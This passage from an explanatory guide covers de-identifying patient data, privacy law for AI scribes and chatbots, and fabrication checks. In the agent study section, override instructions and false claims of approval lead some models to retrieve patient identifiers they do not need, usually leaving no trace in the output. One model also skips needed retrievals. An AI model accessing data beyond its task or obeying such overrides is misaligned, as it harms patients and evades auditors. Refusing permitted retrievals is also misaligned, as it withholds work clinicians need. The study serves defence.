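For Mrs Pritchard, the hospital could keep her age of 78, her warfarin and both doses. It would have to remove her name, her address, the exact date of admission and the phone number of her next of kin. If a nurse had also written that she "ran the village school for thirty years", anyone from the village would know who she was. A filter that searches only for the first 17 items would probably leave that sentence in.

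Identifying details can also remain in images. EPIC describes a Google medical AI project whose team had a process for removing identifying information but overlooked x-rays that showed patients' jewellery.

Removing dates can also make data less useful for care, as AMIE's error over two undated heart measurements showed. An assistant needs exact dates to work out which warfarin dose is current, although a researcher can count how many patients take the drug without them.

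The other route, expert determination, can preserve more detail. Someone with suitable statistical and scientific expertise analyses the data and concludes that the risk of identification is "very small", which the regulation does not define numerically. The expert must consider what other information the expected recipient could reasonably obtain, and must document the methods and results. An expert might allow admission dates if the hospital shifted all of a patient's dates by the same random number of days, which preserves the intervals between them. The conclusion applies to a particular kind of data and recipient, so a hospital should not assume it still holds if it later publishes the file.

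### The unfinished revision of the Security Rule

The Security Rule sets out how organisations must protect electronic PHI. HHS last modified it in 2013 and proposed a much stricter version in late December 2024. According to Mondaq's *Final Action On HIPAA Security Rule Modifications Now Projected For July 2027*, the proposal would expand the requirements for encryption and multi-factor authentication, and require organisations to keep an inventory of their technology. At least once a year, covered entities would also have to get written verification from each business associate that it had certain technical safeguards. A hospital would need this verification from the supplier of its scribe.

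More than 100 hospital systems, provider organisations and industry associations urged HHS to withdraw the proposal, citing its cost and timetable. TechTarget's *OCR director defends HIPAA updates* reports that Paula Stannard, who heads the HHS office that enforces HIPAA, said her office had yet to decide which parts, if any, it would adopt. The government has moved the expected date for final action from May 2026 to July 2027. The law firm Clark Hill notes that the existing rule remains fully enforceable in the meantime. A supplier that advertises compliance with the "new" Security Rule is referring to a proposal.

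### Health data under EU and UK law

Unlike HIPAA, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to almost any organisation that handles personal data. It puts health data in a "special category" and forbids their use unless an exception applies. The organisation also needs a lawful basis, which the GDPR requires for any use of personal data. The UK kept most of these rules in the UK GDPR after leaving the EU.

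Consent is one possible legal basis for using patient data, but usually not the best one for ordinary care. For scribes, NHS England thinks the most likely basis is a task in the public interest, combined with the exception for health and care. A private clinic would probably need a different basis, such as legitimate interests, but could use the same exception.

#### Coded data and anonymous data

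The GDPR applies to pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the name and someone keeps the key, but not to anonymous data, from which nobody can reasonably identify a person. It was less clear whether pseudonymised data are also personal data for a company that receives them without the key.

The EU's Court of Justice took up that question in *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular for comments. It replaced the names with codes and sent some of the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte, which its privacy notice had not mentioned. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU bodies, found that the SRB should have told people about Deloitte.

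The court held that coded data are not automatically personal data for everyone who holds them. The comments were personal data for the SRB, because it could link them to their authors. They were personal data for Deloitte only if it had reasonable means of identifying the authors, including by combining the comments with other information. But the SRB's duty to tell people which recipients would get their data depended on its own position when it collected the data, regardless of whether Deloitte could identify anyone.

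The case arose under a separate regulation for EU bodies, which defines personal data as the GDPR does. Suppose a hospital in Lyon replaces patients' names with codes and sends the notes to an AI company. The notes remain personal data for the hospital, which must name the company, or at least the kind of company, in its privacy notice. The company may be able to argue that the notes are anonymous in its hands, but that would be hard to show for clinical notes full of dates, places and family details, and harder still for a scribe company that also holds recordings of the patients' voices.

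The ruling does not bind UK courts, but they may take it into account. Guidance from the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), follows a similar approach. HIPAA uses a different definition, so a file that meets its safe-harbor list may still count as personal data in Europe if the hospital can link its rows back to patients.

#### Impact assessments

An organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment before it starts a kind of processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. In the assessment, it describes the data and the purpose, considers whether the use is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and the measures against them. If a high risk remains, the organisation must consult the regulator before processing begins.

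NHS England thinks AI scribes are highly likely to need a data protection impact assessment, because they usually process health data on a large scale and the technology is new, and it provides a template. For a discharge tool, a useful assessment would cover more than the supplier's encryption, including, for example, what happens when a nurse files one patient's contact details in another's chart.

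#### England's position on scribes

In March 2026, NHS England said that clinicians do not need a patient's explicit consent to use an ambient scribe for that patient's individual care. According to Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026), the ICO and the National Data Guardian contributed to the guidance, so it carries more weight than a hospital's own reading of the law.

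Clinicians can rely on implied consent to use the scribe under the common law duty of confidentiality, a body of English case law that applies alongside the UK GDPR. Consent can be implied only if patients know what is happening, so the clinician must tell them about the scribe at the start of the session. If a patient says no, the clinician cannot use it, so clinics still need staff who can write their own notes. A formal objection under the UK GDPR is weaker in one respect, because the organisation can override it if it has compelling grounds.

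The position covers only individual care. Research and the training of AI products have separate requirements, and NHS England tells organisations to make sure suppliers do not use patient data for purposes beyond the individual's care. The hospital should be the "controller", which decides why and how to use the data, while the supplier follows its instructions. A supplier that makes a significant part of those decisions may become a joint controller, with its own legal responsibility.

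Scribes also record information about other people. If Mrs Pritchard mentions that her daughter has a clotting disorder and is getting divorced, the doctor may need the disorder in the record but probably doesn't need the divorce. A filter that deleted every mention of a relative would also delete the family medical history. NHS England leaves the decision about what to keep to the clinician, who should remove unneeded details about third parties during review.

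NHS England also says that people's special rights over fully automated decisions do not apply to scribes, because scribes do not make decisions about care. That reasoning would not apply to a program that issued prescriptions by itself, as Utah's pilots allow.

### Consumer chatbots

HIPAA usually does not apply when someone types their symptoms into a chatbot at home, because the company behind the chatbot is not their doctor or insurer and does not work for either. This is true even if the same information is in their hospital record. Other US laws may apply, such as the federal ban on deceptive business practices, which covers companies that break their own privacy promises.

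The November 2026 changes to HIPAA's Privacy Rule will make it easier for patients to move hospital records into such products. By July 2027, a provider must send electronic records to a patient's "personal health application" on request if it can readily do so. An application qualifies only if its data are managed by or primarily for the individual, rather than for a provider or insurer. According to DLA Piper's *HHS Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes To Right Of Access* (2026), HHS stated that these applications are by definition not subject to HIPAA, but declined to name specific technologies that qualify.

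Mayer Brown's *HHS Finalizes Major HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes* (2026) adds that portals run by or for hospitals and insurers generally won't meet the definition, while some products sold directly to consumers may. Two chatbots could therefore run on the same model and hold the same blood test results, but HIPAA would cover only the one in the hospital's portal, and a patient could easily miss the difference.

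Under the GDPR, by contrast, the company would need a lawful basis and an exception for health data, regardless of where it got the data. If it offered a consumer chatbot with no health professional involved, it would usually have to rely on the user's explicit consent.

#### California's AB 1979

California has closed part of the gap with AB 1979, the law that also protects clinicians' independent judgment. It treats a business that offers a "health care chatbot" as a health care provider under the Confidentiality of Medical Information Act (CMIA). The CMIA generally forbids providers to share, sell or otherwise use medical information for purposes not necessary for the patient's care, unless the patient authorises it or the law permits it.

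Assembly Member Mia Bonta, who wrote the law, had products like ChatGPT Health in mind. When OpenAI launched it in January 2026, her office criticised the company for asking millions of users to upload their medical records (Office of Assemblymember Mia Bonta, 2026). Bonta later argued that voluntary commitments to protect such data were not enough, according to the Medical Board of California.

The text that GovBuddy reproduces defines a health care chatbot as a generative AI system with a natural language interface that gives adaptive, human-like responses. Its maker must market it as facilitating or supporting health services to consumers, and it must use information about the consumer's physical or mental health to do so, including information that it infers. The business must also offer it so that people can manage their health information, or for the diagnosis, treatment or management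 of a medical condition.

From 1 January 2027, the CMIA subjects these businesses to the same confidentiality duties and penalties as other providers (Sheppard, *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy*, 2026). A violation that causes economic loss or personal injury can be a misdemeanour. The chatbot may still use a person's health data to answer their questions, but the company may not sell the data to an advertiser without authorisation.

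The marketing condition leaves a large gap. If a company advertises a general-purpose chatbot as a writing and coding tool, the law may not cover conversations about a user's cancer, however much health information the user discloses. A separate product with "health" in its name would be much more likely to be covered.

It is also unclear how far the law protects what a chatbot infers. An analysis by California Assembly staff said that an earlier version would clarify that the CMIA protects "health care chatbot information". The final act defines that term but uses it only to describe which chatbots are covered. It does not add the term to the CMIA's definition of medical information, which does name data collected by mental health and reproductive health apps. A court could still protect an inference such as "probably pregnant" as information about a patient's condition in a provider's possession.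 But a company could argue that someone who has only chatted with software is not a patient, or that the user never disclosed the inference to it.

### Applying the rules to five situations

Whether a doctor may paste notes into a chatbot depends mainly on the account. Some AI companies sign business associate agreements for their business products. Personal accounts normally have no such agreement, so pasting in an identifiable note unlawfully discloses protected health information, even if the company never looks at it. Deleting the patient's name is not enough, because the note may still contain identifying details such as dates, a hospital number or the name of a village school. The doctor can instead ask a general question, such as how doxycycline interacts with warfarin.

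Researchers can sometimes use patient data that is not fully de-identified. HIPAA lets a hospital release a "limited data set", which can include dates and towns but not names, phone numbers or most other direct identifiers, if the recipient signs an agreement on its use. Researchers can also use identifiable data with patients' authorisation, or with a waiver from an ethics board or privacy board.

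Error logs can contain patient data, which is easy to overlook. When a program fails, it often saves the request that caused the failure so that engineers can investigate. For a clinical assistant, that request is the prompt, which may contain pages of a patient's record. A hospital that sends its logs to an outside monitoring service needs the same kind of contract with that service as for the scribe. Masking everything in the logs would make failures harder to investigate, because an engineer has to see both the draft and the notes to find out why the fabrication filter missed an invented allergy. One solution is to keep only a request number, a time and an error code in the routine log, and to store the full text separately for a short period, with access for a few named staff.

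| Situation | Block | Mask | Allow | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scribe under a hospital contract | Other patients' data; the supplier's use of data for its own purposes without permission | Usually nothing in the patient's own note | The patient's identity and the history the task needs | The purpose is care, and the contract binds the supplier |
| Clinician pasting notes into a public chatbot | Any note that could identify a patient | Masking helps only if it fully de-identifies the note | General clinical questions | No contract covers the disclosure |
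| Patient-facing bot | Other people's records; in California, sale or unrelated use of data by health chatbots without authorisation | Account numbers and other details the answer doesn't need | The patient's own data, after an identity check if the bot draws on hospital records | Patients may see their own data, but HIPAA covers the bot only if it works for a provider or insurer |
| Research export | The key that links codes to names | The 18 identifiers, or whatever an expert specifies | More detail with authorisation, a waiver or a limited data set agreement | The purpose is no longer the patient's care, and coded data may still be personal data in Europe |
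| Error logs | Transfer to outside services without a contract | Names, numbers and free text in routine logs | Full text for a few staff investigating a fault, for a limited time | Engineers rarely need to know who the patient is, but safety checks may need the text |

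## How identifiers are detected and blocked, and what gets through

Once a hospital has decided which data each recipient may have, it needs software that can find everything else in ordinary prose. Phone numbers are fairly easy to find because they have a fixed shape. A sentence about a patient's old job has no such shape, yet it may identify her just as well. Most good detectors therefore combine several methods. An invented two-line note about Mrs Pritchard shows what each one finds:

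> Mrs Pritchard, 78, NHS no. 999 123 4551. Warfarin cut to 3 mg on 14/10/2026. Mother had Parkinson's. Ran the village school in Netherby for 30 years. Call daughter Jane on 01632 960417 before discharge.

### Patterns and checksums for numbers

A pattern describes the shape of an identifier, such as two digits, a slash, two digits, a slash and four digits for a date. In this note, patterns match the date, the phone number and the ten-digit NHS number.

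Many ten-digit numbers are not NHS numbers, so the software can also test the last digit, a checksum. It multiplies the first nine digits by 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 2, adds the results, divides the total by 11 and subtracts the remainder from 11. For Mrs Pritchard, the total is 318 and the remainder is 10, which gives 1, the last digit of her number. Only about one in eleven random ten-digit numbers passes this test, so it removes most false alarms. But if a clerk mistypes one digit of a real NHS number, the number fails the test, and a filter that relies on the checksum lets it through.

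Patterns are usually right about what they flag, but they miss many identifiers. Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, measured each method separately on American intensive-care nursing notes while developing an open-source toolkit. Patterns alone had a recall of 25.7% and a precision of 87.1%. (Recall is this field's word for sensitivity, and precision is its word for predictive value.)

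A product's "PII detection" may cover little more than such numbers. Red Hat's *Deploy a privacy-focused AI assistant*, a software vendor's template for a healthcare assistant, describes its PII detection as protecting Social Security numbers and medical IDs. A filter that caught only those would leave Mrs Pritchard's name in the note.

### Named-entity models for names and places

A named-entity model learns from notes in which people have marked the names, places and dates. It then labels each word in a new note based on the words around it. "Mrs" makes it likely that "Pritchard" is a name, and "the village school in" makes it likely that "Netherby" is a place. The model should also find "Jane", but it may label "Parkinson" as a person.

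Older tools look words up in lists of surnames and towns, which makes them more likely to flag words that aren't identifiers. When Burkin added US census lists to a detector that already used a language model, recall rose from 96.3% to 96.7%, but precision fell from 71.7% to 51.7%.

Many named-entity models were trained on the i2b2 corpus, a set of American records that researchers prepared for a 2014 competition. Burkin cites a test in which one such model found 39% of the names in the nursing notes, while dictionary tools found 97%. A supplier's score on i2b2 is therefore a poor guide to how well its tool will work at a hospital whose notes look different.

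### Language models for indirect clues

A language model can read the whole note and list phrases that might identify someone. It can usually use context to classify "Parkinson's" as a disease rather than a person's name. If its instructions cover indirect clues, it can also list "ran the village school in Netherby for 30 years", which no pattern would match.

Burkin's software looks up each listed phrase in the note and discards any that the model invented or reworded. Having the model rewrite the entire note without the identifiers is riskier, because it may change other things too. *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* (Kuo, Soltan and colleagues, 2025) found that one small model that was supposed to remove names added an injury from a month earlier that was not in the note.

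Models also miss identifiers that only local staff would recognise. Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, tested eight language models on children's cancer notes from Texas Children's Hospital. With instructions based on HIPAA's 18 identifiers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 61 local terms, such as "TCH" for the hospital and the names of its buildings. When the instructions named most of these kinds of terms, it missed 13. Palacios and colleagues wrote the new instructions after studying errors in the same notes, so the improvement may be smaller on new notes.

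Combining methods finds more identifiers. In Burkin's nursing notes, the language model alone found 95.6% of identifiers and the named-entity model 87.0%. Together they found 98.7%, mostly because the named-entity model added places. Precision fell from 87.6% with the language model alone to 57.1% with both, because the software removed anything that either model flagged. If the named-entity model flagged "Parkinson", the software would remove it even if the language model had read it correctly.

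Burkin tried to recover some precision by having the language model review the findings. When the language model could overrule the named-entity model on anything except places and organisations, precision rose by about 12 points, but the system missed two more identifiers. When the language model also reviewed its own findings, it discarded about a quarter of the real identifiers. Palacios and colleagues tried 14 arrangements of several passes or models, and none scored better overall than a single pass with good instructions.

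### Block, mask or replace

Blocking would stop Mrs Pritchard's whole note, whereas masking would turn it into this:

In one example of a redacted clinical note, placeholders replace the names of the patient and her daughter, the patient's NHS number, a date, an occupation and a phone number. The note still shows the patient's title (Mrs), her age (78), the cut in her warfarin dose to 3 mg, her mother's Parkinson's and the instruction to call her daughter before discharge.

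The numbers in the tags matter, because without them a model could confuse the mother with the daughter. The third option replaces each identifier with a realistic substitute, or surrogate:

> Mrs Holloway, 78, NHS no. 999 765 4323. Warfarin cut to 3 mg on 02/10/2026. Mother had Parkinson's.
>
> Worked in education. Call daughter Ruth on 01632 960882 before discharge.

The surrogates have to be consistent so that the record still shows the model who did what and in what order. For example, "Pritchard" becomes "Holloway" throughout, and every date moves back by the same 12 days. The software keeps a private table of the replacements and uses it to restore the real values in the finished draft.

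Restoring the real identifiers can introduce errors. Suppose the model recommends a blood test a week after the dose change and writes "9 October". That date is not in the table, because the model calculated it from the false date of the dose change. Unless the software moves every date in the draft forward by 12 days, the GP will see a blood test requested for a day before the dose was cut. This error is harder to spot than a leftover tag such as [DATE].

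That makes surrogates a better fit for research exports, where nobody needs the real values back. They also offer some protection when the detector misses something. *Automated redaction of names in adverse event reports using transformer-based neural networks* explains that a missed real name is hidden among the false ones, and a reader can't easily tell which is which.

### Recent test results

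Burkin compared several tools on nursing notes that contained 889 identifiers. Palacios and colleagues used 100 cancer notes with 5,322 identifiers. Kuo and colleagues used 3,650 radiology and pathology records from Oxford hospitals, in which clinicians had marked 17,496 identifying words. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues, 2025) tested tools on 2,000 American discharge summaries and 204 Canadian referral letters.

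| Text | Tool | Recall | Precision | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing notes | Language model, named-entity model and patterns | 98.9% | 54.3% | Burkin |
| Nursing notes | Language model and patterns | 96.5% | 83.2% | Burkin |
| Nursing notes | Stanford/Penn de-identifier, a trained model | 96.1% | 63.6% | Burkin |
| Nursing notes | OpenAI Privacy Filter | 32.9% | 59.2% | Burkin |
| Cancer notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.0% | 88.3% | Palacios and colleagues |
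| Cancer notes | OpenMed, a trained model | 80.1% | 69.4% | Palacios and colleagues |
| Cancer notes | Patterns only | 57.4% | 96.4% | Palacios and colleagues |
| Radiology and pathology | One clinician, checked against another | 98.6% | 96.7% | Kuo and colleagues |
| Radiology and pathology | Microsoft Azure's de-identification service | 95.0% | 92.8% | Kuo and colleagues |
| Radiology and pathology | GPT-4 | 92.4% | 87.4% | Kuo and colleagues |
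| Discharge summaries | Llama 3.3 | 94% | 73% | Aghakasiri and colleagues |
| Discharge summaries | Presidio | 80% | 34% | Aghakasiri and colleagues |

Comparing tools within one set of notes is safer than comparing them across sets, because tests score differently. Some count words and others count whole names or dates, and Burkin counts an identifier as found if the software detected any part of it. Burkin worked alone, and his clinical notes all come from one Boston hospital. The Oxford tests ran in spring 2024, so newer models would probably do better than the version of GPT-4 tested then.

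Results for Presidio, Microsoft's free toolkit, vary widely with the notes and the rules of the test. On the referral letters its precision was 17%, partly because Aghakasiri and colleagues counted the removal of a clinician's name as an error. On a subset of 100 letters where clinicians' names also had to be removed, its precision was 38%, and it found 65% of identifiers. In *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification* (2026), it found 91% of identifiers with 61% precision.

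Local differences can be just as large with other tools. Stanford's TiDE found 75.9% of the identifiers in the Texas cancer notes but about 97% in 49 neurology notes from the same hospital. AnonCAT, one of the tools tested in Oxford, at first found 24% of phone numbers because it did not recognise the hospital's extensions and pager numbers. After Kuo and colleagues trained it on local examples, it found 99%, but its recall for names fell from 98% to 79%. A hospital that adapts a detector should therefore retest it on every kind of identifier.

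### Why 98% recall leaves so many notes with a leak

Privacy depends on removing every identifier from a note. If a note contains 30 identifiers and the detector has a 98% chance of finding each one, the chance that it finds them all is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%, so nearly half of such notes would still contain at least one identifier. At 99.9% recall, about 97% of these notes would have every identifier removed. Reaching 95% would require recall of about 99.8%, which no tool in the table achieves.

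Thirty identifiers is not an extreme number. The Texas cancer notes contained about 53 each.

The calculation assumes that misses are independent, and they often aren't. A detector that fails to recognise an unusual surname may miss it every time it appears in a patient's notes. This clustering leaves more notes clean than the formula predicts, but the remaining notes leak more identifiers. *Automated redaction of names in adverse event reports using transformer-based neural networks* suggests using the clustering by sending a person any text that the software flags as possibly still containing a name.

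Burkin's results show how much the number of identifiers per note matters. His most sensitive detector missed 10 identifiers in 1,307 nursing notes, so at least 99% of those notes had no identifiers left. His 494 discharge summaries contained about 59 identifiers each. On these, the same detector had 95.3% recall and missed 1,371 identifiers, nearly three per summary. Almost all of those were names Burkin had generated to fill blanks in already de-identified text, so the result for real summaries could be much better.

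Average recall also gives every identifier the same weight. Of the 6,901 names in the Oxford records, 6,870 belonged to staff and 31 to patients, so a tool could miss every patient's name and still find 99.6% of names. A hospital testing a filter should measure recall for patients' names separately.

The answer key can be incomplete too. Palacios and colleagues found that the models had removed 414 items that the human annotators had not marked. An expert reviewed 49 of them and judged them all to be real identifiers. After the team added the missing terms to the answer key for ten notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6's recall on those notes with the basic instructions fell from 97.2% to 84.7%. The team had picked the ten notes where the models and annotators disagreed most, so the drop would be smaller across the whole set, but a reported recall of 97% can still be too high.

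### What identifies a patient after the listed identifiers are gone

A filter can remove every identifier on a list and still leave a patient recognisable. Suppose a hospital admits 50,000 people a year and one admission in 25,000 is for a particular rare disease. The hospital's name, the year and the diagnosis narrow the search to about two patients. Adding the month will often narrow it to one. A neighbour or a local reporter may know who had the disease.

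Palacios and colleagues cite a 2013 demonstration with hospital discharge data from Washington State. The data included the hospital, the diagnosis and the attending physician, but no names or addresses. The researcher used news reports about 81 named patients to match 35 of them to a single record each, which revealed the rest of the medical history in that record.

Removing the whole sentence about the village school would help protect Mrs Pritchard, and a research team studying warfarin would lose nothing. A rare diagnosis is harder to deal with because it is often what the researchers want to study. The hospital could use broader age bands or give only the year of admission, but it may also have to limit who receives the file.

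None of the recall figures above measures this risk. Kuo and colleagues recommend testing it directly, for example by trying to link redacted records to public information.

### Clinical terms blocked by mistake

Many conditions are named after people. If a filter treats "Parkinson" as a surname, "Mother had Parkinson's" becomes "Mother had [NAME]", which loses the family history. Kuo and colleagues suspected that fractures named after people partly explained why GPT-4 did much worse on reports of bone and joint X-rays than on general pathology reports, but they did not count those errors. A list of protected medical terms helps, but the filter must still remove "Parkinson" when it is a person's surname, as in "Dr Parkinson".

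Masked dates can hide which warfarin dose is current, and masked ages can hide whether a patient is 80 or older, which partly determines the dose of apixaban. Burkin found that named-entity models tag every age, so he added a rule that leaves ages under 90 unmasked, as HIPAA allows.

Aghakasiri and colleagues examined 500 wrongly removed items from each of several tools to see whether the removals changed clinical information. Removing "stop" from "stop smoking", for example, counted as a change. For Llama 3.3 on the discharge summaries, 252 of the 500 removals changed clinical information, and physicians judged that 195 of those could affect diagnosis or treatment. The model wrongly removed about 25 items per summary, so roughly 10 per summary could affect diagnosis or treatment. The same calculation for the referral letters gives fewer than two per letter.

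Hospitals can reduce these errors through the instructions they give a model. When Palacios and colleagues added pairs of wrong and right examples showing which clinical text to keep, precision rose for all seven models that produced usable output, by an average of about five points. The right balance depends on how the text will be used. A research team can usually accept some lost text in exchange for fewer leaks, but a tool drafting Mrs Pritchard's discharge summary must keep her diagnosis. Masking can also interfere with fabrication checks, which compare the draft with the notes.

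### Text that skips the filter in Amazon Bedrock

Even an accurate detector misses identifiers in text it never receives. Developers using the fabrication check in Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, label the reference material "grounding source" and the user's question "query". According to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, text with only those labels goes to the fabrication check and skips the other filters, including the one for sensitive information.

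A developer could therefore switch on both filters, label Mrs Pritchard's notes as the grounding source, and unknowingly exempt them from the personal-data filter. To prevent this, the developer can give the notes a second label, "guard_content", which sends them through both filters. A hospital can test its own setup by putting an invented phone number in the notes and checking whether the personal-data filter reports it.

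### Improper access that leaves no trace in the output

An output filter checks only what the assistant writes, so it can't detect personal data that the assistant retrieved but left out of its answer. This matters most for agents, which are assistants that choose which databases to query. An agent asked whether doxycycline interacts with warfarin might retrieve the patient's address and insurance details, then write an answer that includes neither.

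In *Accessed, never disclosed*, Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026) tested five models on 100 synthetic patient records. Each model ran as an agent with separate tools for retrieving clinical information, laboratory results and direct identifiers such as names and addresses. The identifiers were unique false values, so a simple search showed whether an answer contained any of them.

Five of the nine tasks needed no identifiers: assessing blood sugar control, staging kidney disease, adjusting diabetes drugs, estimating cardiovascular risk and checking drug interactions. The other four did, for example to confirm a date of birth or look up a record number. Lee and colleagues also varied the privacy instructions and the wording of the requests. Some requests included an instruction to ignore privacy rules or a false claim that someone had approved every tool.

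DeepSeek V4 Pro retrieved identifiers in 24.4% of trials that did not need them, Qwen3.6-Plus in 18.8% and GPT-OSS-120b in 10.5%. These figures exclude a setting that told agents to gather everything. Under the strictest privacy policy, the rates fell to between 1.3% and 6.7%. Depending on the model, 48% to 93% of these retrievals left no identifier in the answer, so a check of the output would have missed them. The ones it would have missed all came from requests that tried to override the policy or claimed approval. Retrieving identifiers did not make answers more complete overall.

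Claude Opus 4.8 never retrieved identifiers unnecessarily, but under a milder instruction to avoid them unless strictly necessary, it skipped 15.4% of the retrievals its tasks required. GPT-5.5 made no unnecessary retrievals under that instruction or the strictest policy. Lee and colleagues ran these two models only once, with different settings from the other models, so the comparison between models is rough.

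The team then tested gates that decide whether to allow a retrieval. They ran the gates on 5,188 retrievals that DeepSeek had proposed under the strictest policy, and 1,356 of these retrievals were unnecessary.

| Gate | Unnecessary retrievals allowed | Necessary retrievals blocked |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek reviews its own request | 12 of 1,356 (0.9%) | 48 of 3,832 (1.3%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 reviews it | 0 | 22 of 3,832 (0.6%) |
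| A rule allows it only if the task needs identifiers | 0 | 0 |

The rule scored perfectly because it used labels the researchers had already given each task. Both reviewing models also received the criterion behind those labels. Real requests are less clear-cut. For example, "Check whether she can take apixaban and let her daughter know" needs clinical data for one part and a phone number for the other. Still, where a hospital knows in advance that a task needs no identifiers, it can leave out the tool that provides them, which is cheaper and more dependable than asking a second model.

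HIPAA does not require a check that each retrieval is necessary, but a hospital can impose one on its agents. Lee and colleagues recommend recording every tool call with its task and purpose, so that auditors can examine what data an agent accessed as well as what it answered. They also recommend a logged way to override refusals, since staff who cannot get a phone number they need may look for a way around the block.

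Such a gate would protect less with real records than it did in the experiment, where the clinical tools returned data without identifiers. Hospital notes mix clinical data with identifiers, so an agent that opens Mrs Pritchard's note to read her warfarin dose also receives her daughter's phone number unless an input filter removes it first.

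## How grounding and entailment checks detect fabrication

A clinical note contains many sentences, so a language model that fabricates in only a small share of them can still introduce errors. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown et al., 2025) found unsupported content in 1.47% of the sentences in AI-written consultation notes. It classed 44% of those fabrications as major, meaning that they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

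A language model wrote up 25 mock primary care consultations from their transcripts, using each of 18 combinations of prompt and software, which produced 450 notes. Asgari and colleagues recruited 50 doctors and assigned two to each note. The two doctors checked every sentence of the note against the transcript, then checked the transcript for anything clinically relevant that the note had left out. A senior clinician settled their disagreements.

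| | Fabrications | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

At 19 major fabrications per 100 notes, a GP who signs thirty notes a day would have to find five or six. The omission percentage looks low partly because its denominator includes everything anyone said, even small talk. There were more than three times as many major omissions as major fabrications.

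The average also includes some poor configurations. In one experiment, the model broke the transcript into separate facts before writing the note from them. Its 25 notes contained 54 of the 191 fabrications, whereas 25 notes from a structured prompt without that step contained 9. The rate therefore depends on the prompt and the surrounding software as well as the model. Asgari and colleagues are affiliated with a vendor and so have an interest in low figures, though they also published the poor results.

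### What the fabrications look like

Of the 191 fabrications, 43% were outright inventions and 30% were errors of negation, such as recording a symptom that the patient had denied. The rest misstated the context or cause. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* describes an error of cause in which a summary attributed a higher dose of a diabetes drug to "worsening control", but the doctor had raised the dose because the patient tolerated the lower one. Raters in that study found 11 inaccuracies in the AI summaries and 12 in the clinicians' summaries.

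A fabrication can be a single word. One of the chart summaries that Kahl and colleagues collected described the narrowing of a patient's heart valve as "severe" when it was "moderate" in the record, an error that could lead a doctor to choose inappropriate treatment.

Models often invent details that usually appear in the type of document they are writing. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, which tested older GPT models, reviewers found 11 invented follow-up arrangements and 7 invented warnings about when to come back. De-identifying a note can also cause fabrications. In 15 further cases, the model filled in redacted text, once with the word "headache".

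### Why newer rates vary so much

According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for research on medical summaries, published fabrication rates range from 1.47% to 61.6%. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* reports an average rate of 33.6% for single models advising on stroke treatment and 20.6% for several model-driven agents working together.

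Two more recent studies used software for the checking. Ayadi, Geissler and Schmidhuber (2026), in *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives*, had three models explain menstrual-health data to patients. Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026), in *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, had two openly available models write discharge summaries for 200 American hospital admissions. The Stanford discharge pilot, which used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro according to *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?*, relied on physicians' feedback instead.

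| Text | Counted per | Share unsupported | Checked by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation notes | Sentence | 1.5% | Doctors |
| Discharge summaries at Stanford | Summary | 2% | Doctors |
| Menstrual-health summaries for patients | Claim | 18% to 24%, by prompt | Small entailment model |
| Discharge summaries from two open models | Fact | 35% and 36% | Language model |

The low figures come from doctors and the high ones from software that applies a strict rule. Dua and colleagues count a fact as unsupported if even one meaningful detail is missing from the notes, while a busy doctor may let a small discrepancy pass. The models and tasks also differ, so the table can't show how much of the gap is due to the checker. A hospital that compares two suppliers' rates should first ask what each supplier counted and whether doctors or software did the counting.

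### The four steps of a grounding check

A fabrication filter typically gives a draft a grounding score, a number from 0 to 1 for how well the source supports it. One common way to compute the score has four steps:

1. Split the draft into claims that each state one fact.
2. For each claim, retrieve the passages in the source that are most likely to bear on it.
3. For each claim and passage, estimate the probability that the passage entails the claim, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it.
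4. Combine the results for the claims into a score for the draft.

A passage entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the passage is. "Warfarin reduced to 3 mg daily" entails "she takes warfarin" and contradicts "she takes 5 mg of warfarin a day". It is neutral towards "she is allergic to penicillin" because it gives no information about allergies. The probabilities of entailment, contradiction and neutrality add up to 1.

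Suppose that Mrs Pritchard's draft includes this sentence: "Mrs Pritchard, who is allergic to penicillin, received doxycycline for a chest infection and continues warfarin." It contains four claims. With invented but realistic probabilities, the check might produce this:

| Claim | Closest passage in the notes | Entailed | Neutral | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She had a chest infection | "Admitted with chest infection" | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
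| She received doxycycline for it | "Doxycycline started for chest infection" | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| She continues warfarin | "Warfarin reduced to 3 mg daily" | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| She is allergic to penicillin | "Allergies: none recorded" | 0.02 | 0.86 | 0.12 |

The allergy stands out because nothing in the notes supports it. The probability of contradiction stays low, since "none recorded" may mean only that nobody asked. If the allergy list read "no known drug allergies", most of the probability would move to contradiction. The filter must therefore check for missing support as well as conflict, or it would let through this allergy and most other plausible-sounding inventions.

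#### Splitting the draft

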